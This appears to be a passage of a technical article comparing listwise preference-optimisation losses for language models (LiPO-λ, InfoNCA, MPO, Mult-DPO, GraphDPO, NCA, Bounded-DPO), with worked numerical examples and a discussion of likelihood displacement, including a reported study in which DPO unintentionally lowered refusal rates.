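LiPO-λ multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by this number and adds up the results:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}=\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{i,j}\,\log\big(1+e^{-(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)}\big)$$

A pair gets a large weight if its labels are far apart and swapping the two responses would change the upper part of the list. The sum excludes pairs of tied responses. The difference in gain between the top and bottom labels is 50 times as large in the spread-out list above as in the near-tie.

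Dividing the scores in the mould example by 10 gives labels of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The model ranks the vinegar advice first, then the good answer, the invented trial and the refusal. With base-2 logarithms, swapping the vinegar advice and the good answer would change the DCG by 0.29. Swapping the invented trial and the refusal would change it by only 0.014, because their labels are closer and they are in the last two places. The first pair therefore gets about 22 times the weight of the second. The net pull is 0.22 on the good answer, 0.15 on the invented trial and 0.10 on the refusal. The good answer therefore benefits most, which it doesn't under the full-ranking loss.

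In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and had a reward model compare every pair. Each response's label is its average probability of winning, not a score taken directly from a judge's scale, so it measures quality relative to the other samples.

It is less clear that DCG is the right metric for a chatbot. The discount makes sense for search results, which people read from the top, but a chatbot shows only one response. LiPO-λ also ranks responses by implicit reward, and the top one isn't necessarily the one that users will see. At the first training step all the implicit rewards are zero, so the weights depend on how the software breaks ties.

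### Scores as a target distribution

InfoNCA turns the scores into a target for the model to match. Chen and colleagues (not the Chen of S-DPO) introduced it in their paper on noise contrastive alignment, where they objected to discarding UltraFeedback's scores. They start with the task of identifying which of K shuffled responses came from the ideal model $\pi^*$, when the other K − 1 came from the reference model.

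If response $i$ is the ideal model's, the probability of drawing this particular set is

$$\pi^*(y_i\mid x)\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x)=\frac{\pi^*(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}\prod_{j=1}^{K}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x)$$

The product on the right is the same for every candidate. Before seeing the responses, each position is equally likely, so by Bayes' rule the probability that response $i$ is the right one is its ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios. The ideal model is the solution of the standard objective, with $\alpha$ now as the price of leaving the reference model, so its ratio is $e^{r_i/\alpha}/Z(x)$. The $Z(x)$ cancels:

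$$P(i\text{ is from }\pi^*)=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

The answer to the task therefore depends only on the scores. A model in training implies its own answer, obtained by putting its implicit rewards in the same formula. InfoNCA is the cross-entropy between the two, which is lowest when they agree:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}\;\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}$$

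As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the differences between the $r_i/\alpha$ grow without limit, so the highest-scoring response gets a target of 1 and the rest get 0, unless there is a tie for first place. The only remaining term is the one-versus-many softmax loss, which is the DPO loss when K is 2. A very large $\alpha$ gives every response the same target, which the model already meets if it is still identical to the reference model.

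These are the targets for the list of mould answers. The last row uses a related loss that Liu and colleagues tested. This loss divides each label by the sum of the labels and has no temperature.

| Target | Good answer (9) | Invented trial (6) | Refusal (4) | Vinegar advice (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, α = 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| InfoNCA, α = 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
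| InfoNCA, α = 3.33 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Labels divided by their sum | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The gradient on each response is its target minus its current share. With $\alpha=3.33$, the gradient is 0.29 for the good answer, 0.06 for the invented trial, 0.07 for the refusal and $-0.42$ for the vinegar advice. Training stops once the shares match the targets, whereas the one-versus-many loss widens the gaps indefinitely.

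The implicit rewards measure only change from the reference model, so a target of 0.05 for the vinegar advice doesn't mean that the model should give that advice one time in 20. With $\beta=0.1$, targets of 0.58 for the good answer and 0.05 for the vinegar advice require the ratio of their probabilities to be about 27 billion times as large as it was under the reference model.

Chen and colleagues use a default $\alpha$ of 0.01 and describe UltraFeedback's scores as running from 0 to 10. If the scores enter the loss on that scale, a best response that leads by 0.1 points gets a target about 22,000 times the runner-up's. InfoNCA with its default setting is then almost the same loss as S-DPO and makes little use of the scores, except when responses tie for the top. Chen and colleagues also tried $\alpha$ values up to 3.33, and the scores have much influence only near the top of that range.

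Chen and colleagues prove that InfoNCA's loss recovers the ideal model exactly, given unlimited model capacity and data. The proof assumes that the responses are independent samples from the reference model. The main experiment doesn't meet this condition, because it uses UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of other models.

Training on other models' responses may do less damage than it seems. For any given set of responses, regardless of their source, the cross-entropy is lowest when the implicit rewards equal the scores divided by $\alpha$, up to a shared constant. The source does affect which responses the model learns this relation on. Responses from GPT-4 and a dozen other models provide little information about a fault that only the model in training has, and four responses per prompt are far from unlimited data.

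A smaller discrepancy is that the derivation computes the model's answer to the task from the plain log-ratio between the trained and reference models, but the final loss multiplies that log-ratio by $\beta$, as in DPO. The exact solution then weights each response by $e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}$ instead of $e^{r/\alpha}$. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.01 by default, so a one-point gap in the scores requires a difference of 10,000 in the log-ratios, and training ends long before the model reaches the theorem's optimum.

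Like DPO, InfoNCA uses only the differences between responses. A companion loss, NCA, scores each response separately, which affects the preferred response's own probability.

### What a single score leaves out

A refusal and a fabrication can both score 5, for opposite reasons. In *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep the criteria separate at first, giving each one, such as helpfulness or honesty, its own target distribution over the responses. They then mix these distributions with a set of weights λ and train on the mixture with a cross-entropy like InfoNCA's.

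Mixing distributions and averaging scores can produce different targets. Suppose three responses score (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) for helpfulness and honesty. Their average scores are equal, so averaging gives each a target of one third. If each criterion's distribution is instead a softmax of its scores with a temperature of 1, an equal mixture gives 0.44 to each of the lopsided responses and 0.12 to the balanced one. A helpful fabrication can therefore keep a large target because it does well on one criterion, which is the opposite of what a developer wants when trying to suppress every failure type.

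Sun and colleagues vary the weights during training and argue that users can later change them to adjust the model's behaviour without retraining. As the formulas are written, however, the model doesn't receive the weights as an input. The loss is also linear in the target, so training on randomly varying weights has the same expected loss as training on their average. The separate criteria affect which average the model learns, but the loss doesn't train it to switch between criteria.

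### Several preferred responses

Often the data has several acceptable responses and no reliable order among them. The loss in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, or MPO, sets one group against another. Researchers also know the method by its earlier name, SWEPO. With $Y^+$ as the preferred group and $Y^-$ as the rejected group, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in Y^+}e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{i\in Y^+}e^{\hat r_i}+\sum_{i\in Y^-}e^{\hat r_i}}$$

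The fraction is the Plackett-Luce probability that a member of the preferred group ranks first. With one preferred response, the loss equals S-DPO's.

If the data has scores, MPO puts every response above the mean score for its prompt in the preferred group and the rest in the rejected group. The mean of 9, 6, 4 and 1 is 5, so the response with the invented trial is preferred. The loss pulls it up with a strength of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the good answer. A full ranking also pulls it up at this stage, but only because it has to overtake a worse response, and would later push it down relative to the good answer. MPO never does this because it has no term that ranks one preferred response above another. Whether MPO suppresses a fault therefore depends on how bad the other sampled responses are. In the experiments with on-policy responses, the developers partly avoid this by sampling five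 responses and using only the best two and the worst two.

The weighted version of MPO gives more influence to responses with unusual scores. It replaces each implicit reward with

$$\hat r_i+\alpha_w\,|S_i-S_{\mathrm{mean}}|$$

where $S_i$ is the score and $\alpha_w$ sets the strength. With $\alpha_w=0.5$, the pull on the good answer rises from 0.33 to 0.53, and the pull on the invented trial falls from 0.20 to 0.07, since its score is close to the mean. The push on the vinegar advice rises from 0.47 to 0.58, while the push on the refusal falls from 0.06 to 0.02.

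The method needs the absolute value, but one of the paper's appendices omits it and adds the signed difference $S_i-S_{\mathrm{mean}}$. This lowers the vinegar advice's term in the loss, as if the model had already learned to avoid it, and the push on that advice drops to 0.03, less than a tenth of its unweighted value. The accompanying text describes the opposite effect, a stronger push on worse responses. Developers implementing the method should follow the main text.

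*Multi-Preference Optimization* also has a theorem that more responses per prompt reduce bias at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Bias here is the difference between the mean of a single measurable attribute, such as length, under the trained model and its true mean among acceptable responses. If the lengths of acceptable responses have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the bound is 100 tokens for one preferred response per prompt, 50 for four and 25 for 16.

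The proof is essentially the formula for the error of a sample mean. It assumes that the trained model's mean equals the mean of the preferred responses in the data, and it doesn't use the MPO loss or the rejected responses. It would apply equally to ordinary fine-tuning on good answers.

The bound is also very loose. It adds up the errors on different prompts as if they all had the same sign, but with independent samples they mostly cancel. With 60,000 prompts and one preferred response each, the standard error of the overall mean is only 0.4 tokens. The theorem gives no reason to prefer more responses per prompt to more prompts, which is the comparison that matters for the hypothesis about failure types.

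Zhu and colleagues ask for more than a preferred response in first place. In Mult-DPO, the event to explain is that every preferred response ranks above every rejected one. The exact Plackett-Luce probability of this event is a sum over all orders of the k preferred responses. Ten preferred responses have 3,628,800 orders, and a cleverer formula still needs about a thousand terms. Zhu and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with k independent draws from the whole set, each in proportion to the responses' weights. Their event is that the draws produce each preferred response exactly once:

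$$p_{\mathrm{MN}}=k!\prod_{i\in Y^+}\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\hat r_j}}$$

The Mult-DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With one preferred response, it also reduces to S-DPO. Zhu and colleagues prove that $p_{\mathrm{MN}}$ never exceeds the exact probability, so the Mult-DPO loss is an upper bound on the exact loss. It exceeds the exact loss by at most $(k-1)\log(1+A/B)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the total weights of the preferred and rejected groups.

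If the good answer and the invented trial again form the preferred group, the exact probability is 0.131 and the substitute is 0.100. The guarantee weakens as training succeeds because $A/B$ grows. Zhu and colleagues suggest using more rejected responses or harder ones, which raises $B$.

Apart from a constant, the Mult-DPO loss is k times a cross-entropy whose target gives an equal share to each of the k preferred responses and zero to the rest. MPO accepts any division within the preferred group, so a model can bring the MPO loss close to zero by raising the probability of only one preferred response. Mult-DPO pushes hardest on the preferred response with the lowest probability. In the example, it pushes up the invented trial with a strength of 0.65 and the good answer with 0.43. This preserves variety among good answers when the preferred group is labeled correctly, but it makes a mislabeled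 response in that group more harmful.

The equal target also goes beyond what the data contains. Once the preferred responses have all the weight, the exact Plackett-Luce probability is 1 however that weight is split among them. Mult-DPO still adjusts the model until the preferred responses have equal implicit rewards, although nobody judged them equally good. For data with several levels, such as star ratings, Zhu and colleagues repeat the comparison at each level, comparing each group with everything below it.

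### Ties and answers that can't be compared

GraphDPO, from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, handles data in which only some responses have an order. It represents each recorded preference as an arrow from the better response to the worse one. Every response that has something below it then contributes a one-versus-many loss against those responses alone:

$$\ell_i=-\hat r_i+\log\Big(e^{\hat r_i}+\sum_{j\,:\,i\succ j}e^{\hat r_j}\Big)$$

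The full loss is the average of these terms. For a strict ranking, it equals the full-ranking Plackett-Luce loss divided by K − 1. When one response is preferred to a group of tied ones, it equals the one-versus-many loss.

GraphDPO is most clearly useful when a strict order would be arbitrary. For example, a developer may not want to say whether an invented trial is worse than a needless refusal. GraphDPO can put both in one layer, below the good answer and above the vinegar advice, so that no term compares them. The good answer then gets a pull of 0.24, the invented trial 0.19 and the refusal 0.27, while the vinegar advice gets a push of 0.70. The two middle answers still rise without a comparison between them, because both are better than the vinegar advice.

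When the preferred group has several responses, GraphDPO compares each one separately with the rejected responses and leaves the other preferred responses out of the calculation. Unlike in Mult-DPO, the preferred responses therefore don't compete with each other for probability. However, like a sum of separate pair losses, GraphDPO treats the comparisons as independent when they aren't. For the same two groups as before, the product of its probabilities is 0.085, while the exact probability is 0.131.

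All the experiments in *Beyond Pairs* use layers, which can't express every partial order. Suppose a developer considers a minor fabrication clearly better than a major one, but a refusal incomparable with either. Even if the refusal shares a layer with one fabrication, it has to rank above or below the other. The formula can handle this case because it works for any set of preferences without cycles. It also has a version that gives uncertain preferences fractional weights, but no experiment tests either option.

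GraphDPO can also add a verified solution, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem, as a response ranked above every incorrect sample. This helps early in training, when a weak model may produce no correct sample to prefer. The extra term's weight starts at about a quarter to a third of the number of samples and gradually falls to 1.

### One list under every loss

The table below collects the first updates on the four mould answers. A positive number means that a response's log-probability rises, and a negative number means that it falls. The losses have different scales, so the proportions within a row matter more than the size of the numbers.

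| Loss | Good answer | Invented trial | Refusal | Vinegar advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-many softmax | +0.71 | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Full-ranking Plackett-Luce | +0.71 | +0.58 | +0.73 | −2.02 |
| LiPO-λ | +0.22 | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.47 |
| InfoNCA, α = 1 | +0.66 | −0.13 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| InfoNCA, α = 3.33 | +0.29 | +0.06 | +0.07 | −0.42 |
| MPO, unweighted | +0.33 | +0.20 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
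| Mult-DPO | +0.43 | +0.65 | −0.13 | −0.95 |
| GraphDPO, middle answers tied | +0.24 | +0.19 | +0.27 | −0.70 |

Every loss makes the vinegar advice less likely, but only the one-versus-many loss and InfoNCA at a low temperature do so for all three faulty answers. More information about quality therefore doesn't always discourage every fault more strongly. The finer losses grade the faults, and while the worst answer is still probable, they partly reward a less serious fault as an improvement. That is sensible when the aim is a high average score, but the coarse label "rejected" can work better when no type of failure should become more common.

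None of these losses takes the type of failure as an input. They treat two rejected responses with the same score identically, even if one is a lie and the other a refusal, unless the developer supplies separate criteria, as Sun and colleagues do.

| Loss | What the data must contain | What the loss ignores |
|---|---|---|
| One-versus-many softmax | The best response | Order and scores of the others |
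| Full-ranking Plackett-Luce, PRO | A strict ranking of all K responses | Size of the gaps; ties |
| f-RPO | A strict ranking of all K responses | Size of the gaps; ties |
| LiPO-λ | A label between 0 and 1 for each response | Pairs with equal labels |
| InfoNCA | A score for each response and a temperature | Nearly all score differences below the top when the temperature is very low |
| Mixture of criteria (Sun and colleagues) | A target distribution for each criterion and a set of weights | Which criterion a response failed, once the targets are mixed |
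| MPO | A preferred and a rejected group; scores for the weighted version | Order within each group |
| Mult-DPO | A preferred and a rejected group | Order and scores within each group |
| GraphDPO | Ordered layers, with ties allowed | Size of the gaps between layers |

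## What happens to the probability of each response?

All the losses compared on the list of mould answers depend only on differences between implicit rewards, so they don't determine the overall level of those rewards. Suppose a prompt has one preferred and three rejected responses, β is 0.1, and training could end in either of two ways.

| | Preferred response's reward | Each rejected response's reward | One-versus-many loss | Preferred response's probability |
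|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | −1 | −3 | 0.34 | 22,000 times lower than at the start |
| Second outcome | 1 | −1 | 0.34 | 22,000 times higher than at the start |

The preferred response leads by 2 in both cases, so its share of the total weight is 0.71 and the loss is the same. Dividing an implicit reward by β gives the log of the probability ratio, so the ratio is e^−10 in the first case and e^10 in the second.

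The first outcome is an example of likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less probable while its margin over the rejected one grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign when the probability shifts to equally good responses and catastrophic when it shifts to much worse ones.

The freed probability is tiny in itself. In experiments on summaries of Reddit posts, *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports average log-probabilities between about −105 and −150. Even −105 is a probability of less than one in 10^45, so no user would ever have seen that exact summary. Displacement still matters because the model uses the same parameters for similar responses, so good answers with other wording may also become less likely.

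Some fall may also be harmless. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that DPO inevitably lowers the preferred response's likelihood. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before preference training, so the reference model already fits them closely. If the preferred responses were samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio would be

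$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

which is never positive, so any change to the model would lower it. But "inevitably" is too strong. The average runs over all the responses that the reference model could produce, and a model can still raise the probability of the particular responses in its training set. Razin and colleagues found subsets of UltraFeedback on which it did.

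### Why both responses can fall

Yuan and colleagues explain displacement through the gradients of the two log-probabilities, here $g_w$ for the preferred response and $g_l$ for the rejected one. After one small DPO step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

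where $C$ is a positive number that includes the learning rate and $\beta$. The inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$ measures how far a parameter change that raises one response also raises the other. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement.

If $\|g_w\|^2$ is 4, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 9 and the inner product is 5, the log-probability of the preferred response changes by −1 and that of the rejected response by −4, in units of $C$. Both fall, but the margin grows by 3. If the two norms are swapped, the changes are +4 and +1, so the rejected response becomes more likely, which is bad for a developer who wants to eliminate an unsafe answer. The preferred response rises and the rejected one falls only if the inner product is smaller than both squared norms. On the Reddit summaries, both log-probabilities had risen by the end of training for Mistral 7B, and both had fallen for Llama-3 8B.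 Yuan and colleagues often found a larger gradient for the rejected response, which makes it more likely that both probabilities fall.

Shared words are one cause of a large inner product. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were only "Positive" and "Negative", the correct label became more probable. When both continued with the same word, "sentiment", the correct response became less probable, and its probability fell more steeply when the shared ending was longer. DPO raises the probability of the shared words after the correct label and lowers it after the wrong one. The two contexts are nearly the same, so these changes interfere.

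The approximation doesn't fully explain this result. The probability of the correct response should have risen with either ending, given the measured inner products. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a first-order approximation is too loose here.

Razin and colleagues derived a different measure of similarity, the CHES score. To compute it, they sum the model's internal vectors over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They trained models with DPO on separate groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs. The higher a group's score, the more the preferred response's log-probability fell, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose. Edit distance, which counts changed words or characters, had no such relation. Pairs with a long rejected response tend to have high scores, so length matters here as well.

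### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues show displacement with a single prompt and one-word responses. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" as its reaction to a statement. Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most. Each word has an output vector, and training moves the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Subtracting one vector from the other removes much of the negative meaning they share, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

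This seems to conflict with the sentiment experiment, in which the probabilities of one-word responses changed as intended. Yuan and colleagues' proof for that case assumes that the internal state is frozen and that the model spreads its probability evenly over a number of words. Razin and colleagues let the state change, and their models usually began with most of the probability on the preferred word.

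The most worrying result came from a safety test in which Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests and marked refusals as preferred to answers that complied. Both models were already fairly cautious, so for over 70 per cent of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. Although no pair marked compliance as preferred to refusal, DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rates instead, but the problem returned when more than about 15 per cent of the pairs were used.

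*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a more general account, called the squeezing effect. A language model scores each possible next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When gradient descent lowers the log-probability of one token, it also raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table shows one such step, of size 1 on the scores, for a choice among four tokens.

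| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.010 |
| After a push on D | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| After a push on B | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.007 |

Pushing D down lowers its probability by less than 0.01, but A gains 0.09, nearly all of it from B and C, which the step did not directly push down. Pushing B down also raises A's probability, but most of that gain comes from B. Squeezing is therefore worse when the rejected token was already improbable, which is common with responses from other models and less common with on-policy responses.

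The pull on the preferred response would exactly cancel this side effect if both responses were single tokens and the model could adjust each score independently. But real responses diverge after a few words, and from then on the pull and the push act on predictions that follow different text, so the pull only partly cancels the side effect. Ren and Sutherland therefore describe squeezing in full DPO training as more complicated than in the one-token case. They suggest squeezing may explain why models trained too long with DPO repeat phrases, since the most likely continuation keeps gaining probability.

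Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) say in *3D-Properties* that the lost probability disperses randomly among unseen responses, whereas Ren and Sutherland expect it to concentrate on the most likely output. Yan and colleagues trained a small network on four prompts with ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it along with the rejected ones, while the two unseen responses gained. The effect was mild when the network initially gave both the preferred and the rejected responses a fairly high probability, as it would with on-policy data.

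A network with ten responses can't settle that disagreement for a language model. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses kept falling under DPO in a model with half a billion parameters. This confirms that probability moves to other responses but doesn't show which ones. The refusal experiment is more informative because a judge can sort any new response into refusal or compliance. To find out whether displacement has increased fabrication or faulty logic, a developer would need a similar test for each.

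### Does a larger set help?

None of these studies measures how displacement changes as the number of rejected responses grows. Chen and colleagues come closest in their paper on InfoNCA. They report that the preferred response's likelihood falls when training on either pairs or scored sets of responses, but they don't compare the size of the fall at different values of K.

Yuan and colleagues' approximation does extend to the one-versus-many softmax loss. Let $q_i$ be rejected response $i$'s share of the weight among the rejected responses alone, and $g_i$ the gradient of its log-probability. With $\eta$ as the learning rate, one step changes the preferred response by about

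$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx \eta\beta(1-p_w)\Big(\|g_w\|^2-\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i\,(g_w\cdot g_i)\Big)$$

With several rejected responses, a weighted average replaces the single inner product, so N does not directly affect whether the preferred response's probability rises or falls. Adding a rejected response makes a fall more likely if the new response is more similar to the preferred response than the other rejected responses are, and less likely if it is less similar. A rejected response that is nearly a copy of the preferred one has all the weight in a pair, but only a quarter of it at the first training step if there are three other rejected responses. One unlucky draw should therefore matter less in a larger set.

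The softmax weights may undo some of that benefit. When a training step raises the probability of the preferred response, the rejected responses with the most similar gradients tend to become more likely too. The loss then gives them more weight, which raises the weighted average similarity. Averaging losses such as DMPO keep the weights equal, so they should be less prone to this.

Squeezing also depends on the loss. With many rejected responses, the softmax loss initially pushes each one down much less than summed DPO pairs do, so the side effects of each push should be smaller. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to rejected responses that already have low probability, because DPO doesn't reduce their gradient enough. The softmax loss gives such responses little weight only once their implicit rewards have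 fallen below those of the other responses.

The refusal experiment also suggests a reason to vary the rejected responses. If both responses in a pair are refusals, no term in the loss discourages compliance. Including a harmful answer in the rejected set would add such a term. But training would still lower the probability of the rejected refusal, which is much like the preferred one, so a developer would do better to replace the rejected refusal with the harmful answer than to keep both.

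### Limiting the push on rejected responses

The simplest remedy is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, its negative log-probability, with a weight that Cho and colleagues call α (unrelated to InfoNCA's temperature). DPO raises the preferred response's probability with a strength of at most β, which shrinks as the margin grows, while the added loss keeps a constant strength of α. With the common values β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added loss is at least ten times as strong. Cho and colleagues trained on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs to make the effect visible, and DPO with the added loss drove the preferred responses' probability towards 100 per cent, far from the reference model. In the refusal experiment, the added loss stopped the refusal rate from falling but raised it less than filtering did.

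Cho and colleagues propose to limit the push instead. Their loss, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of the trained and reference models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BDPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

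With λ = 0.5, the mixture probability of the rejected response can't fall below half its reference probability, even if the trained model never produces that response. At β = 0.1, the rejected response can then add at most 0.07 to the margin, and any further gain has to come from the preferred response.

This puts a lower bound on the preferred response's probability. Both ratios start at 1, so if the loss never rises above its starting value, the preferred response's ratio stays at least as large as the mixture's, which is never below $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the preferred response keeps at least half its original probability.

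Cho and colleagues prove this for one pair per prompt and leave larger sets to future work, but the same argument works for larger sets. With the same mixture in the softmax loss for each of N rejected responses, the loss starts at log(N + 1). It stays at or below that value only if the preferred response's ratio raised to the power β is at least the average of the mixture ratios raised to the same power. That average is at least $(1-\lambda)^\beta$, so the floor on the preferred response's ratio is again $1-\lambda$ for any N.

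The guarantee is weaker in practice because training lowers the average loss over thousands of prompts, and the loss on any one prompt can still rise. The limit also weakens suppression, because once a rejected response is 100 times less probable than at the start, the mixture reduces the push on it to about 1 per cent of what it would otherwise be. A developer might want the push to continue if the response is dangerous.

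Bounded-DPO's gains over DPO were modest. On IFEval, which tests whether responses follow checkable instructions, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27.2 with Bounded-DPO and 25.3 with DPO. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the scores were 74.3 and 72.7. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller model got 30.0 per cent right with Bounded-DPO and 27.5 per cent with DPO. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences of this size could partly be due to chance.

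Weakening the push may also make the model generalise less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's pull from its push and finds that on familiar kinds of prompt, the pull has most of the effect on the model's responses. On unfamiliar prompts, the push begins to shape the responses later in training. The paper suggests that this helps explain why DPO generalises better than fine-tuning on good responses alone.

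### Scoring each response alone

NCA, the companion to InfoNCA, fixes the level of each reward by judging every response separately. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a response comes from the ideal model $\pi^*$ or from the reference model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given response came from the ideal model is

$$P(\text{ideal}\mid x,y)=\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

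Putting the trained model in place of the ideal one turns this into $\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. No other response appears in the formula, so there is no shared constant to cancel. Chen and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by β, as in DPO, to get $\sigma(\hat r)$. The loss for guessing the source correctly is then

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r(x,y))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\sigma(-\hat r(x,y))\big]$$

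Nobody can sample from the ideal model, but its probabilities are the reference model's times $e^{r/\alpha}/Z(x)$, with α again as InfoNCA's temperature. The first average is therefore a weighted average over responses from the reference model. With K scored responses, Chen and colleagues estimate $Z(x)$ by the mean of $e^{r_j/\alpha}$ and obtain

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[w_i\log\sigma(\hat r_i)+\frac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-\hat r_i)\Big],\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

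The weights $w_i$ are InfoNCA's targets. The first term raises each implicit reward and the second lowers it.

If training could adjust each response freely, each reward would settle where the two forces balance:

$$w_i\big(1-\sigma(\hat r_i)\big)=\frac{\sigma(\hat r_i)}{K}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat r_i=\log(K w_i)$$

With one preferred response and a very low temperature, the preferred response's weight is 1 and its reward settles at log K. The rejected responses have weights of zero, so their rewards fall without limit. At a higher temperature, every response's reward has a finite target. With α = 3.33, for example, the rewards for the mould answers settle at 0.84 for the good answer, −0.06 for the invented trial, −0.66 for the refusal and −1.56 for the vinegar advice. At β = 0.1, the invented trial would keep more than half of its original probability, which is a poor result if the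 aim is to eliminate fabrication.

If one response in K is good, the loss uses 1/K as an estimate of how often the reference model gives a good response. An ideal model that gave only good responses would produce them K times as often, and log K is the log of that increase. With β = 1, the preferred response's probability ratio is exactly K. A smaller β increases it to $K^{1/\beta}$.

| K | Preferred response's reward at balance | Rise in its probability at β = 0.1 |
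|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | About 1,000 times |
| 4 | 1.39 | About 1 million times |
| 16 | 2.77 | About 1 trillion times |

The target increase in the preferred response's probability under NCA therefore depends on the number of rejected responses, even if the extra ones are duplicates. Some of these targets are impossible, since a short answer that starts with a probability of 0.01 can become at most 100 times as likely. In a real model, the probabilities of different responses also depend on the same parameters, so training may never reach the balance point even when it exists.

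For the two outcomes at the start of this section, the NCA loss is 1.43 when the preferred response has become less likely and 0.88 when it has become more likely. At the first training step, however, all the rewards are zero, so NCA gives exactly half the update of the one-versus-many softmax loss, in the same proportions. The two losses behave differently once the rewards change. With K = 4, NCA's pull on a preferred response is 0.38 at a reward of 0, 0.66 at −1 and 0.09 at 1, so NCA resists a continuing fall in that response's probability, although it can't prevent an initial one.

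Chen and colleagues found that the preferred response's likelihood rose with NCA and fell with DPO. They expected this to matter most for mathematics and code, where the preferred response is often a correct solution that the model needs to keep probable. In 2024 they tested two models on UltraInteract, a dataset of paired solutions to reasoning problems, mixed with pairs from UltraFeedback. They averaged the scores over eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics.

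| Model | Before preference training | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

Both models are now old, and NCA's lead over DPO has a different source in each. For the smaller model, DPO did little harm on average, and nearly all of NCA's lead came from three sets of school-level word problems. On one of them, SVAMP, NCA scored 65.3 and DPO 34.1. On HumanEval, a coding test, NCA scored lower than DPO, 26.8 to 31.7. For the larger model, NCA improved only slightly on the starting point, and most of its lead came from DPO making the model worse. Under DPO, the HumanEval score fell from 61.0 to 47.6.

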